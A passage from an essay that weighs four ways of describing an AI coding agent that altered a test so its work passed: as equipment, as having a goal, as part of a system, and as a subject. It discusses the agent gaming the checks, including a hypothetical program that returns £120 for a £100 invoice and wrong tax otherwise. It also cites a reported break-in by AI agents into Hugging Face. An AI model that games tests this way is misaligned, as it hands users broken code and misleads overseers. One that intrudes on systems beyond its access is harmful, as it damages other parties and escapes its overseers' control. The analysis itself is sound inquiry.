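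| part of a system of people and machines | More edits like this wherever managers count passing tests and nobody reads the changes | Let someone else write the tests, and review every change to them | The firm, and each person for their own part |
| a subject | Nothing more about its behaviour, unless we know what it experienced | Explain what was wrong and listen to its reasons | Possibly the agent itself |

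The equipment description is the simplest, and it fits Holtgrave's view that an AI system is only a tool. If the agent confused two files with similar names, locking the tests will probably solve the problem, and talk of goals would only make it sound more mysterious. But suppose the agent responds to the lock by writing a program that returns £120 for a £100 invoice and the wrong tax for all other invoices. This can be called a fault, but a programmer who thought of it only as a fault wouldn't know to look for the next way the agent might get around the tests.

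The goal description leads her to look, and it directs attention to the training, because a new instruction may change what the agent does on this job without changing its general tendency. Describing the agent as having a goal doesn't imply that it deserves blame. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, defines a morally responsible agent as one whom it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish. Nobody blames a bacterium for an infection, even though it meets the strictest of the definitions above, so moral responsibility requires more than minimal agency.

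The system description, which is close to Noller's view of AI as an extension of human action, can identify a cause that the other two miss. A human contractor paid for each passing test might also have edited the test, and then replacing or retraining the agent would not address the cause. Barandiaran and Almendros think that working with a language model can even help form a person's intentions, as well as carry them out. The programmer may have meant to get the tax right, but after an hour of reports about passing tests, she too may be aiming for passes. The weakness of this description is that when responsibility is spread over many people, each can blame the others.

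The edit alone can't justify describing the agent as a subject. If the programmer complains, the agent may well apologise and explain why it changed the figure, but Van Duijn and colleagues consider such self-reports weak evidence of what goes on inside a model. They also say that there is still little evidence on how tools and memory affect the question. Being a subject wouldn't be enough to make the agent blameworthy either, since a newborn baby is a subject and can't be blamed for what it does. But if the agent were a subject, we would have to ask whether repairing it by retraining could harm it, a question that doesn't arise under the other descriptions.

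These descriptions don't exclude one another. The programmer can lock the files, rewrite the instruction and ask a colleague to read the changes. Official language already mixes them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the evaluator METR wrote in August 2026 about the agents' main motive, while the lawsuit that California filed in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported, is against the company. The two are compatible, just as a dog can bite someone for its own reasons and its owner may still be liable.
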